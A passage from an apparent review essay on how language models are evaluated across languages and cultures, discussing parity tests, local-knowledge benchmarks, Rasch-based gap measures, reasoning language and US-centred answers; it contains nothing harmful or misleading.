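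| It should stay the same | Right: the model gives the same figure in English and Korean for the share of the human body that is water. | Wrong: the model gives the correct figure in English and a different one in Korean. |
| It should change | Wrong: when someone asks in Indonesian who the first president was, the model answers "George Washington", as it does in English. | Right: the model answers "Sukarno" in Indonesian and "George Washington" in English. |

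A parity test can detect the wrong figure in Korean because the error lowers the Korean score. But if the Indonesian answer key is a translation of the English one, the test cannot detect the error when a model is asked in Indonesian who the first president was and answers George Washington. The translated key marks that answer correct and would mark Sukarno wrong.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. The chatbot lost marks on the HealthBench benchmark because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish on the US market and its breastfeeding advice left out US federal law.

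A model can give the correct answer while relying on facts about the wrong country. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. A model that answers "21" in Indonesian may have drawn on either country's law, and we can only find out which by asking it other questions.

A parity test that compares only averages can also miss factual answers that change with the language. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* that a model could score 60% in two languages while failing completely different questions. Better models still have this inconsistency. According to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), it has moved to new tasks and is more common with rarer information.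 Some of it is ordinary variation between runs, which is larger in languages with less training data. Testers should therefore repeat a question in each language before concluding that the language caused the difference.

Language is only a clue to the user's situation, so deciding which answers should change is harder than the table makes it look. A medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Sometimes the user gives a better clue, such as their nationality. Resck and colleagues describe models that are told the user is British but still name Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. They count this as a failure to follow instructions, since the user's stated identity should outweigh the language of the question.

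Experts also disagree about whether a model should answer medical questions consistently across languages or adapt to the culture. When Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, anthropologists favoured adapting, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Both sides have a point, because a drug works the same way everywhere, but American and German-language guidelines on osteoporosis recommend different tools for estimating a patient's risk of fracture. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates these two kinds of question, and no evidence about which policy serves users better. Han and colleagues found that making a model as consistent as possible across languages worsens its answers to local questions, so developers can't avoid the decision that way.

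### A polite email in Korean

The examples so far concern *content*, the facts and advice in an answer. A model can get the content right and still break the *norms of interaction*, people's expectations about how an exchange should go. It can also choose the wrong *linguistic form*, such as a dialect or register that doesn't suit the relationship. Oh and colleagues use Korean to show how easily tests overlook interaction norms and linguistic form.

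A Korean work email to a superior often begins with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather. Benchmarks usually treat writing an email as a general skill, so a model that states the request clearly and correctly would pass without the greeting. Similarly, a model can reply "Good question!" in grammatical Korean, but it sounds awkward because congratulating the questioner is an English conversational habit.

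The third example, which concerns form, comes from a Korean internet forum, where a user reported that ChatGPT had started to reply informally to informal messages. The user had thought of it as an assistant, felt a little offended, and decided that it would now have to count as a friend. This user expected to be the superior in the kind of unequal relationship that Brown and Gilman called power, although Giles's theory suggests that the user should have welcomed the match in style. A parity test doesn't check whether the formality of a reply fits the relationship the user expects, just as it doesn't check the choice between *du* and *Sie* in German.

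These three things overlap, since using the right speech level in Korean is itself a way of following a norm. Testing them separately is still useful because a model can succeed at one and fail at another. It might write an email in correct honorifics but skip the expected opening remark about the weather, or include the remark but write it in the style people use with close friends. Evaluators can grade many questions of content with an answer key and check some aspects of form with a program, but judging an interaction takes someone who knows what people in that relationship expect.

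Developers also can't simply copy what people do, because nobody has settled what social position a chatbot has. Zhou and colleagues discuss an AI-generated podcast in which one host brings up the old films a listener's grandmother might watch, and the other agrees that they feel more dramatic. This exchange would build rapport between people, but it doesn't here because neither host has ever watched a film with a grandmother.

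### How much of evaluation is cultural?

Researchers who build cultural tests already know about many of these problems. Zhou and colleagues read 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that explicitly mention culture, and counted the limitations that the authors admitted:

| Limitation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The work covers only a few cultures | 40% |
| Its stand-in for culture, such as food or nationality, is inadequate | 37% |
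| In particular, the stand-in is too coarse to capture differences within a group | 28% |
| It may collect stereotypes as if they were knowledge | 14% |
| It treats culture as fixed | 12% |

In 36% of the papers, nationality was used to draw the boundaries between cultures. The percentages cover only the faults that authors were willing to mention, so the real rates are probably higher. For example, only one paper in eight reported treating culture as fixed, although nearly all benchmarks are fixed lists.

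Zhou and colleagues sort the aims of this work into two groups. *Competence* means adapting to a cultural setting and recognising when adaptation is unwelcome. Speakers of a regional dialect, for example, may want a model to understand the dialect but not to write in it. *Coverage* means including many cultures and describing each in depth. A quiz about a hundred countries has wide coverage, but a high score would be little evidence of competence, since the model never has to decide whether a fact is relevant.

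They doubt that anyone can yet build or test general competence, and propose that developers aim for *localization*, fitting a particular product to particular users. Software companies adapted their programs to many countries long before machine translation worked well, because they only had to translate the words their programs used. Developers of a recipe app could likewise concentrate on which ingredients users can buy and which foods their religion forbids. For a health chatbot, the main difference between users might be how much they understand about medicine, and nationality might hardly matter.

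Oh and colleagues go further and argue that any decision in an evaluation, however technical it looks, can have cultural assumptions behind it. For example, in one study they cite, Chinese and Japanese raters tended to choose the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A company that compared average ratings from Tokyo and Chicago might wrongly conclude that its model was worse in Japanese. Definitions of good writing also vary between cultures, so a model that scores well for concise, linear prose may be matching a preference more common among Western readers.

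*Culture is Everywhere* recommends only that testers examine each choice, and it calls equal performance across languages a crucial goal. Its title is an exaggeration if it means that culture affects every result, since culture doesn't affect whether a model has added two numbers correctly. No team can examine everything, but localization helps because a team that has specified its product and users knows which choices matter most. Its weakness, which Oh and colleagues identify, is that outsiders don't know what they are missing. A team without Korean speakers could specify an email assistant for Korean offices in great detail and never think of the weather. The two proposals work best together, with developers choosing the product and its users helping to define a good result.

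### What models learn from talk about cultures

Tests of cultural knowledge need cultural facts, and several teams have used programs to collect them from online discussions. Zhou and colleagues object that this method can only collect stereotypes, but they are using the word in a technical sense. The sociolinguist William Labov reserved "stereotype" for forms of speech that people talk about, as Americans do with "pop". A program can find a belief about a group only if somebody has written it down, so anything it collects is a stereotype in roughly this sense. The claim is then true almost by definition, and it doesn't imply that the collected facts are false, since people also talk about real differences, such as Midwesterners saying "pop".

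The collections may be full of stereotypes in the ordinary sense of crude or unfair generalisations. Zhou and colleagues give reasons to expect this but don't measure it. The people who write about a culture may be outsiders describing what shocked them. Descriptions also persist after the facts change. People still think of "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport, an image that goes back to the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A collection will also leave out whatever nobody thinks worth saying, which must be a lot if Mor-Lan and colleagues are right about how people talk.

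These are good reasons not to treat such a collection as a description of a culture, but the word "only" is too strong. A Korean office worker who explains online how to write to a manager is also talking about culture, and the advice may be accurate. Zhou and colleagues accept that the collections have some uses.

The objection applies only partly to language models, because they also train on text in which people use their language without commenting on it. A model can learn Korean speech levels from film subtitles and forum arguments as well as from etiquette guides. But where speakers have published little online, more of what a model learns about them probably comes from outsiders' descriptions, many of them in English.

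Ordinary text also lacks much of the context that gives speech its meaning. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes imitated a foreign accent, both to accommodate immigrant parents and as mockery when they were with classmates. A transcript might look much the same in both cases. If models learn more from descriptions of customs than from examples in context, a quiz about customs will overestimate how well the models follow them.

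*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower question, whether models know where a stereotype is current. It uses a dataset of 728 short statements, each annotated with which of 37 regions recognise it as a stereotype. The idea that Mexicans are lazy, for instance, is a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China. The researchers asked four models whether each statement was a recognised stereotype in one of these three countries. Every statement in the dataset is a stereotype somewhere, so the models had to know where each one is recognised and could not succeed just by spotting offensive remarks.

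The models did poorly, mostly because they answered "yes" too often. With English prompts about the United States, the three open models (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) correctly rejected only 13% to 21% of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes there. All three did better at the same task when the prompt was in Dutch. The researchers read the models' explanations for 320 statements that a model got wrong in English and right in Dutch. The English explanation was generic and the Dutch one addressed the American context for 31 of 41 statements with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 51 of 101 with Mistral and 46 of 88 with Qwen, but only 8 of 90 with Llama.

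The result could mean that models pick up stereotypes without learning whose they are, or, more simply, that these models tend to flag any sweeping remark about a group. The three open models were small, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the best current models may do considerably better.

### Harmful speech and the English of safety research

The same gap in knowledge matters for safety, because people in different places find different words harmful. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, note that "banana" can be an insult in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who have supposedly adopted Western values. They also mention a vulgar Chinese word that can express admiration for someone's talent. A safety test written elsewhere and then translated would probably omit "banana" and might count every use of the Chinese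 word as abuse. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, add caste slurs in South Asia and sectarian incitement in the Middle East, which systems trained on English often fail to recognise. Speakers of the same language can also disagree. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa differed significantly over what counts as hate speech.

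However, local opinion cannot be the only standard. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a conflict between respecting a culture's values and protecting the people those values hurt. If most speakers of a language see nothing wrong with an insult to a minority, a test based on their view would score it as acceptable. Hershcovich and colleagues offer no general solution, but recommend working with members of the culture, who are best placed to judge which of its attitudes outsiders can reasonably challenge. In this example, those members would have to include people from the minority.

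Most safety research has not yet addressed this problem because it covers only English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and discarded 28% as irrelevant. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. Lucas and colleagues searched a wider range of venues and found that 189 of 207 safety studies were entirely or mainly about English. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed work published in other languages.

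Benchmark coverage is no better. Uppadhyay and colleagues' whole collection contains only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, nearly all for languages with plenty of digital text.

Parity tests are valuable here if testers check the score for each language as well as the average. Yong and colleagues reanalysed published harmlessness scores for several older models in up to ten languages. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 against 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2, but its lowest score in any language was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for PaLM-2. A translated test can reveal such a difference, but it can't detect insults that its writers had never heard of. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that policymakers and researchers support both translated test sets and ones written for a particular language.

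## Does asking in the local language bring out local knowledge?

A test written in a local language can show that a model gets local questions wrong, but not why. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about Telugu weddings in English, but only 50% of the same questions in Telugu. It may have learned more about these weddings from English text, or it may have learned more from Telugu text but misread more of the Telugu questions. Accuracy depends on both the model's skill in a language and its access to knowledge through that language, and switching to the local language can improve one while worsening the other.

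Scoring can also distort the comparison. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) asked models about local topics in 30 languages and then in English translation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24 percentage points higher in the local languages because its English replies rarely came in a form the scoring program could read.

### What people eat on their birthdays

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a test of everyday facts that people seldom write down, covering 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. Native speakers suggested questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers dropped any that made sense in only one place and kept 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then replaced "your country" with the name of each country, and native speakers translated the questions.

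Five people from each place normally answered each question, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. On average, 3.16 out of five people gave the most popular answer, so there was often no single right answer.

For Spanish and Chinese, which have plenty of digital text, models answered questions about the local culture more accurately in the local language than in English. For Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic, they did better in English. Averaged over 16 models, accuracy was 79% for questions about the United States in English and 12% for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4 scored about 32 points higher on questions about South Korea than on those about North Korea, although both sets were in Korean.

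Myung and colleagues infer that asking in the local language helps once a model is good enough at that language. This is plausible, but *BLEnD* cannot confirm it because it doesn't measure language skill separately from cultural knowledge. Its scoring may also favour some languages. The researchers used programs to reduce words to their basic forms before matching them, but acknowledge that some correct answers were still marked wrong.

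### Asking about China and America in both languages

In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) extended *BLEnD* to vary a question's language independently of the culture it concerned. *BLEnD* already had questions about China in both Chinese and English. They added questions about the United States in Chinese and five other languages. A question about when children start preschool could then be about China or the United States, and in Chinese or English. They call this design the Dual Evaluation Framework and used it to test eight models on 9,500 questions.

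On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on Chinese culture when asked in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on Indonesian culture when asked in Indonesian. On Iranian culture, they scored 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, which the researchers attribute to models with little or no Persian in their training.

These gains are surprising because models usually do worse outside English. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 64% on general exam questions in English and 55% on the same questions in Chinese. Asking in Chinese apparently makes up for that disadvantage when the subject is China. But even when asked in Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on questions about life in the US than on questions about life in Spain.

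Ying and colleagues looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each layer of a model contains thousands of simple units called neurons, which become more or less active as the model processes text. The researchers identified the five neurons in each layer that were most active when a model answered a question in a language such as Chinese. They then calculated what share of these were not among the most active when the model answered the same question in English.

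In both models, this share was higher for questions about China than for questions about America, as expected if asking in Chinese gives access to a separate store of knowledge about China. The pattern also held for most other languages that gave an advantage, such as Korean, but it reversed for Sundanese, which gave no advantage. Spanish was an exception, perhaps because it resembles English.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A Chinese answer about America may contain numbers or brand names that look the same in English, and that alone could make the active neurons overlap more. The Korean instruction printed for this experiment also included a role for the model, that of a South Korean explaining the country to foreigners, while the English one did not. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes neurons that respond to a culture in any language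 from those that respond to a culture and its language together. Ying and colleagues' measure does not separate the two. They also did not switch off the neurons specific to Chinese to see whether the model then lost knowledge about China.

Models' answers are better evidence that they can recall some facts only in the local language and others only in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev looked at the questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages. Even the best models answered only 46% of these correctly in both. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and found that they did slightly better in English on average (23% against 19%), but better in the local language for some cultures. Asking in both languages recovered more facts than asking twice in English with different wording. *Language Models Entangle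 Language and Culture* (2026) found that the language of a request for everyday advice also changes the cultural information that models use in their answers.

### Subtracting skill from knowledge

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) try to measure access to knowledge separately from skill. They estimate how much a model's performance drops when it is asked in another language instead of English, both on questions that need local knowledge and on questions that don't. If the drop is smaller on the local questions, they attribute the difference to better access to local knowledge.

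The researchers tested 79 models in 13 locales, each with its own language. The general questions, which they call culture-agnostic, were 2,058 items from Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions. The local questions came mostly from exams and similar sources in each place, and native speakers chose those that required local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 then translated the local questions into English. All the questions were multiple choice, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

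General and local questions may differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages, but each model has a separate ability for every combination of language and type of question. Three gaps follow from these abilities:

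- **GlobalGap** is ability on general questions in the local language minus ability on them in English.
- **LocalGap** is ability on local questions in the local language minus ability on them in English.
- **KnowledgeGap** is LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

The next table groups the languages by how much digital material exists in them, from least to most.

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
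|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right in English, whatever their type. With gaps of this size, switching to Telugu or Nepali would reduce its accuracy to about 41% on general-knowledge questions but only to about 64% on local ones. The model still does better in English on both types, but it loses much less on local questions than we would expect from its general weakness in the language. This smaller loss is the "masked advantage" of the title.

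In the main results, English did better on general questions for every combination of model and language, with an average GlobalGap of −0.79. Even Chinese and French averaged −0.44 and −0.37. KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of combinations. LocalGap, the difference a user would notice, varied. It was highest for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), where the local language did better, but English was ahead or about level for most of the other languages.

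In KnowledgeGap, a model's country of origin mattered more than the amount of text in a language. The six Chinese models averaged 1.44 on Chinese, compared with 0.74 for the other models. Two models from the United Arab Emirates averaged 1.25 on Arabic, compared with 0.65 for the rest, and three French models averaged 1.05 on French, compared with 0.75. Two models built for European languages in general had no such advantage. The groups are small, but developers who concentrate on one language may well include local material that others don't.

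The study's four frontier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest handicaps outside English, and in most languages their raw accuracy on local questions was higher in the local language. Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller models that had received extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on local questions in the local language than in English. Compared with general-purpose models, KnowledgeGap was higher for the Greek and Polish models and slightly lower for the Persian and Arabic ones, so extra training seems to improve skill in the language more reliably than access to local knowledge.

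### Could translation produce the gap?

The general questions were originally written in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local questions. Both effects increase KnowledgeGap.

Suppose English gives a model an advantage in skill of *s*, the local language gives it an advantage in knowledge of *k*, and translation in either direction lowers performance by *t*. Then GlobalGap is −*s* − *t*, LocalGap is −*s* + *k* + *t*, and KnowledgeGap is *k* + 2*t*. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap cancels the skill advantage but counts the translation loss twice. A translation loss of 0.35, enough to reduce accuracy from 70% to 62%, would produce a KnowledgeGap of 0.70 even if the local language gave no advantage in knowledge.

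Zhang and colleagues checked the translations into English. Native speakers found serious errors in 0% (Telugu) to 7% (Nepali) of questions, and the researchers kept only questions with the top rating. They did not repeat this check for the general questions, which used Global-MMLU's translations. Even a faithful translation can make a question harder. For example, the Chinese name of the Laba festival contains the character for "eight", a clue that it falls on the eighth day of a month, which is lost in the English name "Laba".

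In practice, translation errors may lower accuracy enough to matter. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in machine translations of English benchmarks into European languages were associated with a fall in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points on the affected questions. That is close to the fall in the example above, but the average fall over a whole test would be smaller, and errors alone probably explain only part of the gap.

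*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that GlobalGap may overstate how much worse models perform outside English. It re-examined MGSM, a set of school maths problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT-5 first scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. The difference fell to 1.2 points after the researchers corrected the questions and changed the scoring program to read 2.000 as two thousand in French answers. Each change accounted for roughly half of the improvement. Smaller models still did worse outside English. After the corrections, Gemma 3 12B scored 97% in English and 85% in Swahili.

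Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested more directly whether a question keeps its difficulty in translation. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language to the answers of about 100 language models, allowing for some languages being harder overall. Even so, 31.8% of the Global-MMLU questions they tested and 48.3% of the MGSM problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. In Swahili, 69% of the Global-MMLU questions did.

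This contradicts the assumption that each question is equally difficult in every language, but it doesn't overturn the main result. Translation makes some questions easier and others harder, and much of this could cancel out over 2,058 questions, though that is less likely over the 73 local questions for Japanese or the 75 for Polish. Dhar and colleagues also couldn't detect added difficulty that affects every question equally, because their method removes it along with the overall difference between languages. That kind of difficulty would inflate KnowledgeGap the most.

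Two findings suggest that translation isn't the whole explanation. Hupkes and Bogoychev used human translators, and two of their three best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, still did about six points better in the local language. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same translations, so a loss from translation that was equal for all models can't explain why Chinese models had an unusually large advantage in Chinese.

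But that advantage might come from memorised exam questions. These questions and their answers circulate online, usually in the original language, and developers in China may have trained on more of the Chinese ones. A model that remembers the original wording would do well on general questions in English and local questions in Chinese. It would then have a large KnowledgeGap even without broader access to local knowledge.

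A better test would translate the local questions into English and then back into the local language. If models did worse on the back-translated questions than on the originals, the difference would measure how much translation itself lowers scores, because both versions would be in the same language. Bilingual people could also write each question independently in both languages, so that neither version was a translation.

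### Guesswork and exam questions

The subtraction also assumes that poor skill in a language lowers scores equally on both types of question. The general questions, from Global-MMLU, include science, business and medicine, while the local questions include history, law and customs. If the general questions take more careful reading or reasoning, poor Telugu will lower scores more on those questions, and the method will wrongly count the difference as local knowledge.

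Guessing could have a similar effect, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right and the Rasch model doesn't account for this. Suppose a language model, asked in English, can answer 80% of the general questions and 38% of the local ones without guessing, and guesses the rest. Suppose also that asking in another language reduces its ability to find the answer by the same 1.2 units for both types. Its accuracy would fall from 85% to 66% on general questions and from 53% to 37% on local ones. The Rasch model would convert these drops into gaps of −1.07 and −0.68, giving a KnowledgeGap of 0.39 when the true value is zero.

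This would happen only if the local questions were harder than the general ones, and the bias would reverse if they were easier. Guessing is unlikely to account for the whole gap, because strong models have less need to guess and the frontier models also had a positive KnowledgeGap in nearly every language. Dhar and colleagues found that statistical models with a term for guessing fitted the answers within most languages better than the Rasch model did. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of fitting their model, but none included such a term.

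The exam questions are a reasonable test of factual knowledge. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sorted the errors a large Qwen model made on multilingual tests. One of these tests was INCLUDE, a collection of regional exam questions that supplied the local items for eight of Zhang and colleagues' 13 languages. Most of the errors came from missing facts or faulty reasoning rather than from failing to understand the question.

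But exam boards choose facts they think students should learn, which leaves out most of what *BLEnD* covers. A model might know the date of a Korean constitutional amendment but not what Korean families eat on a birthday. Multiple-choice questions also only require the model to recognise an answer, while users who ask open questions need it to produce one. The evidence for a local-language advantage is therefore strongest for facts taught in school, and it doesn't measure how well a model knows a culture.

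### The language a model thinks in

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, often in English even when the question is in another language. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the language of this reasoning for each question. They tested the models on English questions about other cultures, and the models answered in English. Only the reasoning changed language, so translated questions couldn't distort the results.

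The researchers first had each model translate its own reasoning on 200 questions into 30 languages, then trained it on the translations so that it could reason in whichever language they specified. Next, they had it reason about cultural questions in English and in a language associated with each culture. Another language model judged which answer agreed better with a known fact about that culture. The researchers discarded ties and trained the original model on the winning examples, so that it would learn when to switch languages.

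They tested the results on FORK, which covers food customs, and CulturalBench, which has 1,696 questions about 45 regions. These are the percentages of correct answers for the three Qwen models, before and after training:

| Model | FORK, before | FORK, after | CulturalBench, before | CulturalBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 81.6 |
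| Qwen3-32B | 81.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 82.0 |

Switching languages corrected more answers than it made wrong. The net benefit on cultural questions was about the same for all three model sizes, but on school maths it was smaller for larger models. After training, the models recalled fewer cultural facts in their reasoning, but a larger share of those facts were correct, rising from 48% to 53% for the 4B model.

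Ye and colleagues conclude that larger models will not make up for the limits of reasoning about culture in English. They tested three sizes of one model, which is too few to establish this. The total gain on FORK also fell from more than four points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model without this training, scored 89% on CulturalBench.

The language of reasoning also can't explain all of the gains. Training raised one DeepSeek model's score on CulturalBench from 39% to 49% when it reasoned before answering, and from 30% to 45% with reasoning switched off. Training on successful answers to cultural questions evidently taught it something else, perhaps how to answer such questions at all.

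Making a model reason in the local language can worsen its performance. *MET* (2026) found that forcing a small Qwen model to reason in the user's language, without training it to do so, lowered its score on a test of moral reasoning by about two points on average. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model trained to reason in Japanese did worse than a comparison model on a Japanese test of everyday morality. It also did worse on a test translated from English, so the likely cause was its training, mainly in maths, code and logic, rather than its use of Japanese.

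Reasoning in English has its own drawback, because the model must first translate the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English but sometimes mistranslate the question, and that they would probably have avoided these errors by reasoning in the question's language.

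## When should an answer change with the language, and does it?

Han and colleagues use two questions to show what developers want from a multilingual model. The first asks what share of the human body is water. It is *universal*, because the answer, about 60% for an adult, is the same everywhere. The second asks for the emergency number. It is *locale-dependent*, because the answer depends on the locale, a place with its own laws, measures and customs. Someone in Madrid needs to dial 112, while someone in Mexico City needs 911. Questions about moral and political values don't fit neatly into either group.

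Questions in *BLEnD* and most other tests of local knowledge name the country they are about. Users often leave it out, and sometimes the model's only clue to which country they mean is the language of the question.

### Forty-four questions with no country

Mor-Lan and colleagues built a test called LocQA to find out which place models assume when a question doesn't name one. It has 44 questions, such as what the legal drinking age is, when the fiscal year starts and what kind of plug households use. Sixteen bilingual annotators worked on versions in 12 languages and kept the wording from pointing to a particular country. In Hebrew, for instance, they used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" could only mean Israel's.

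The annotators also supplied the right answers for 49 locales. Spanish has 20 of these, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The total counts the United States, Canada and Switzerland twice, because each appears under two languages. With 44 questions per locale, the test has 2,156 answers.

The researchers put the questions to 32 models, with no instructions or examples. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified which answers each reply presented as correct, choosing from the US answer and those of the language's own locales. People agreed with 92% of 80 sampled judgements.

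*Global bias* measures how much more often replies contain the US answer than coincidence would explain:

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. P_exp accounts for places that happen to share that answer. It is the share of the language's locales whose own answer matches the US one, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a small Spanish test covers only Mexico and Spain and has four questions:

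| Question | Mexico | Spain | United States | Locales matching the US | The model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 911 | 1 of 2 | 911 |
| Shape of a stop sign | octagon | octagon | octagon | 2 of 2 | octagon |
| Legal drinking age | 18 | 18 | 21 | 0 of 2 | 18 in Mexico and Spain, 21 in the US |
| Currency | peso | euro | dollar | 0 of 2 | peso in Mexico, euro in Spain |

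P_exp is (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375. Three of the four replies include the US answer, so P_obs is 0.75 and the global bias is 0.375.

*Regional bias* compares the locales that share a language:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

P_obs(c) is locale c's share of all matches between replies and local answers. The replies in the table contain Mexico's answer four times and Spain's three times, so Mexico's share is 4/7. P_exp(c) is locale c's share of the answer key, where an answer counts once for every locale that has it. Mexico and Spain each have half. Regional bias is therefore 1.14 for Mexico, which the replies over-represent, and 0.86 for Spain.

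In the real test, global bias averaged 0.24 across models and the 11 languages other than English. Replies included the US answer to 50% of questions, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A low score isn't necessarily a good sign, because models that gave fewer answers tended to score lower, and 18% of replies contained no answer that the judge recognised.

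Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the US-centred replies into types:

| Type | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: adds the US answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, the model lists Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. | 17.5% |
| Selection: prefers the valid answer that matches the US | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it says 911. | 8.7% |
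| Erasure: replaces the local answer with the US one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the US Constitution. | 6.5% |
| Framing: explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, it compares Spanish with English. | 1.4% |

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. Erasure gives nearly everyone who asks in that language a wrong answer. Selection gives some users the right answer and others the wrong one. Intrusion, the most common type, gives users the answer they need along with one they don't.

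The evidence that models single out the United States is also weaker than it looks. The judge could only report US answers and those of the language's own locales, so the Korean reply counts as US-centred even though it also lists Japan. To show a special preference for the United States, the test would need to count mentions of another foreign country in the same way.

Within a language, models favoured large and rich countries. In Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A population ten times as large added about 0.19 to a locale's regional score.

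This isn't obviously a mistake. Although the formula gives every locale equal weight, a model that has to guess will be right for more people if it guesses Mexico rather than Honduras. But Hondurans then keep getting the wrong answer, and they can't correct it by writing better Spanish.

### Instruction tuning and longer lists

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models, which only continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. To help the base models answer in the right format, the researchers began each prompt with three solved questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2. Instruction tuning raised global bias in every model family, which they call a "cultural alignment tax". It also tended to lower regional bias.

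They trace both effects to a tendency to list more answers, which developers may have encouraged by rewarding helpful and inclusive replies. The more answers instruction tuning added, the more global bias rose (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

Some of the "tax" may come from the formula. In the example above, a model that listed exactly the right answers for Mexico and Spain would still include the US answer to two of the four questions, so P_obs would be 0.5 and the bias 0.125. The effect is larger in LocQA, because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish locales and a complete list would include its answer every time. This can't happen in Hebrew, Hindi, Italian or Japanese, which have one locale each. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models in those four languages alone would show how much of the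 tax is real.

In another experiment, the prompt named the locale, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones had a higher proportion of US answers among their errors. But the number of US answers can fall even as their proportion rises. If one model makes 30 errors, six of them US answers, and another makes ten, four of them US answers, the proportion is 20% for the first and 40% for the second, but the second is still better for Mexicans.

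### Chinese speakers outside China

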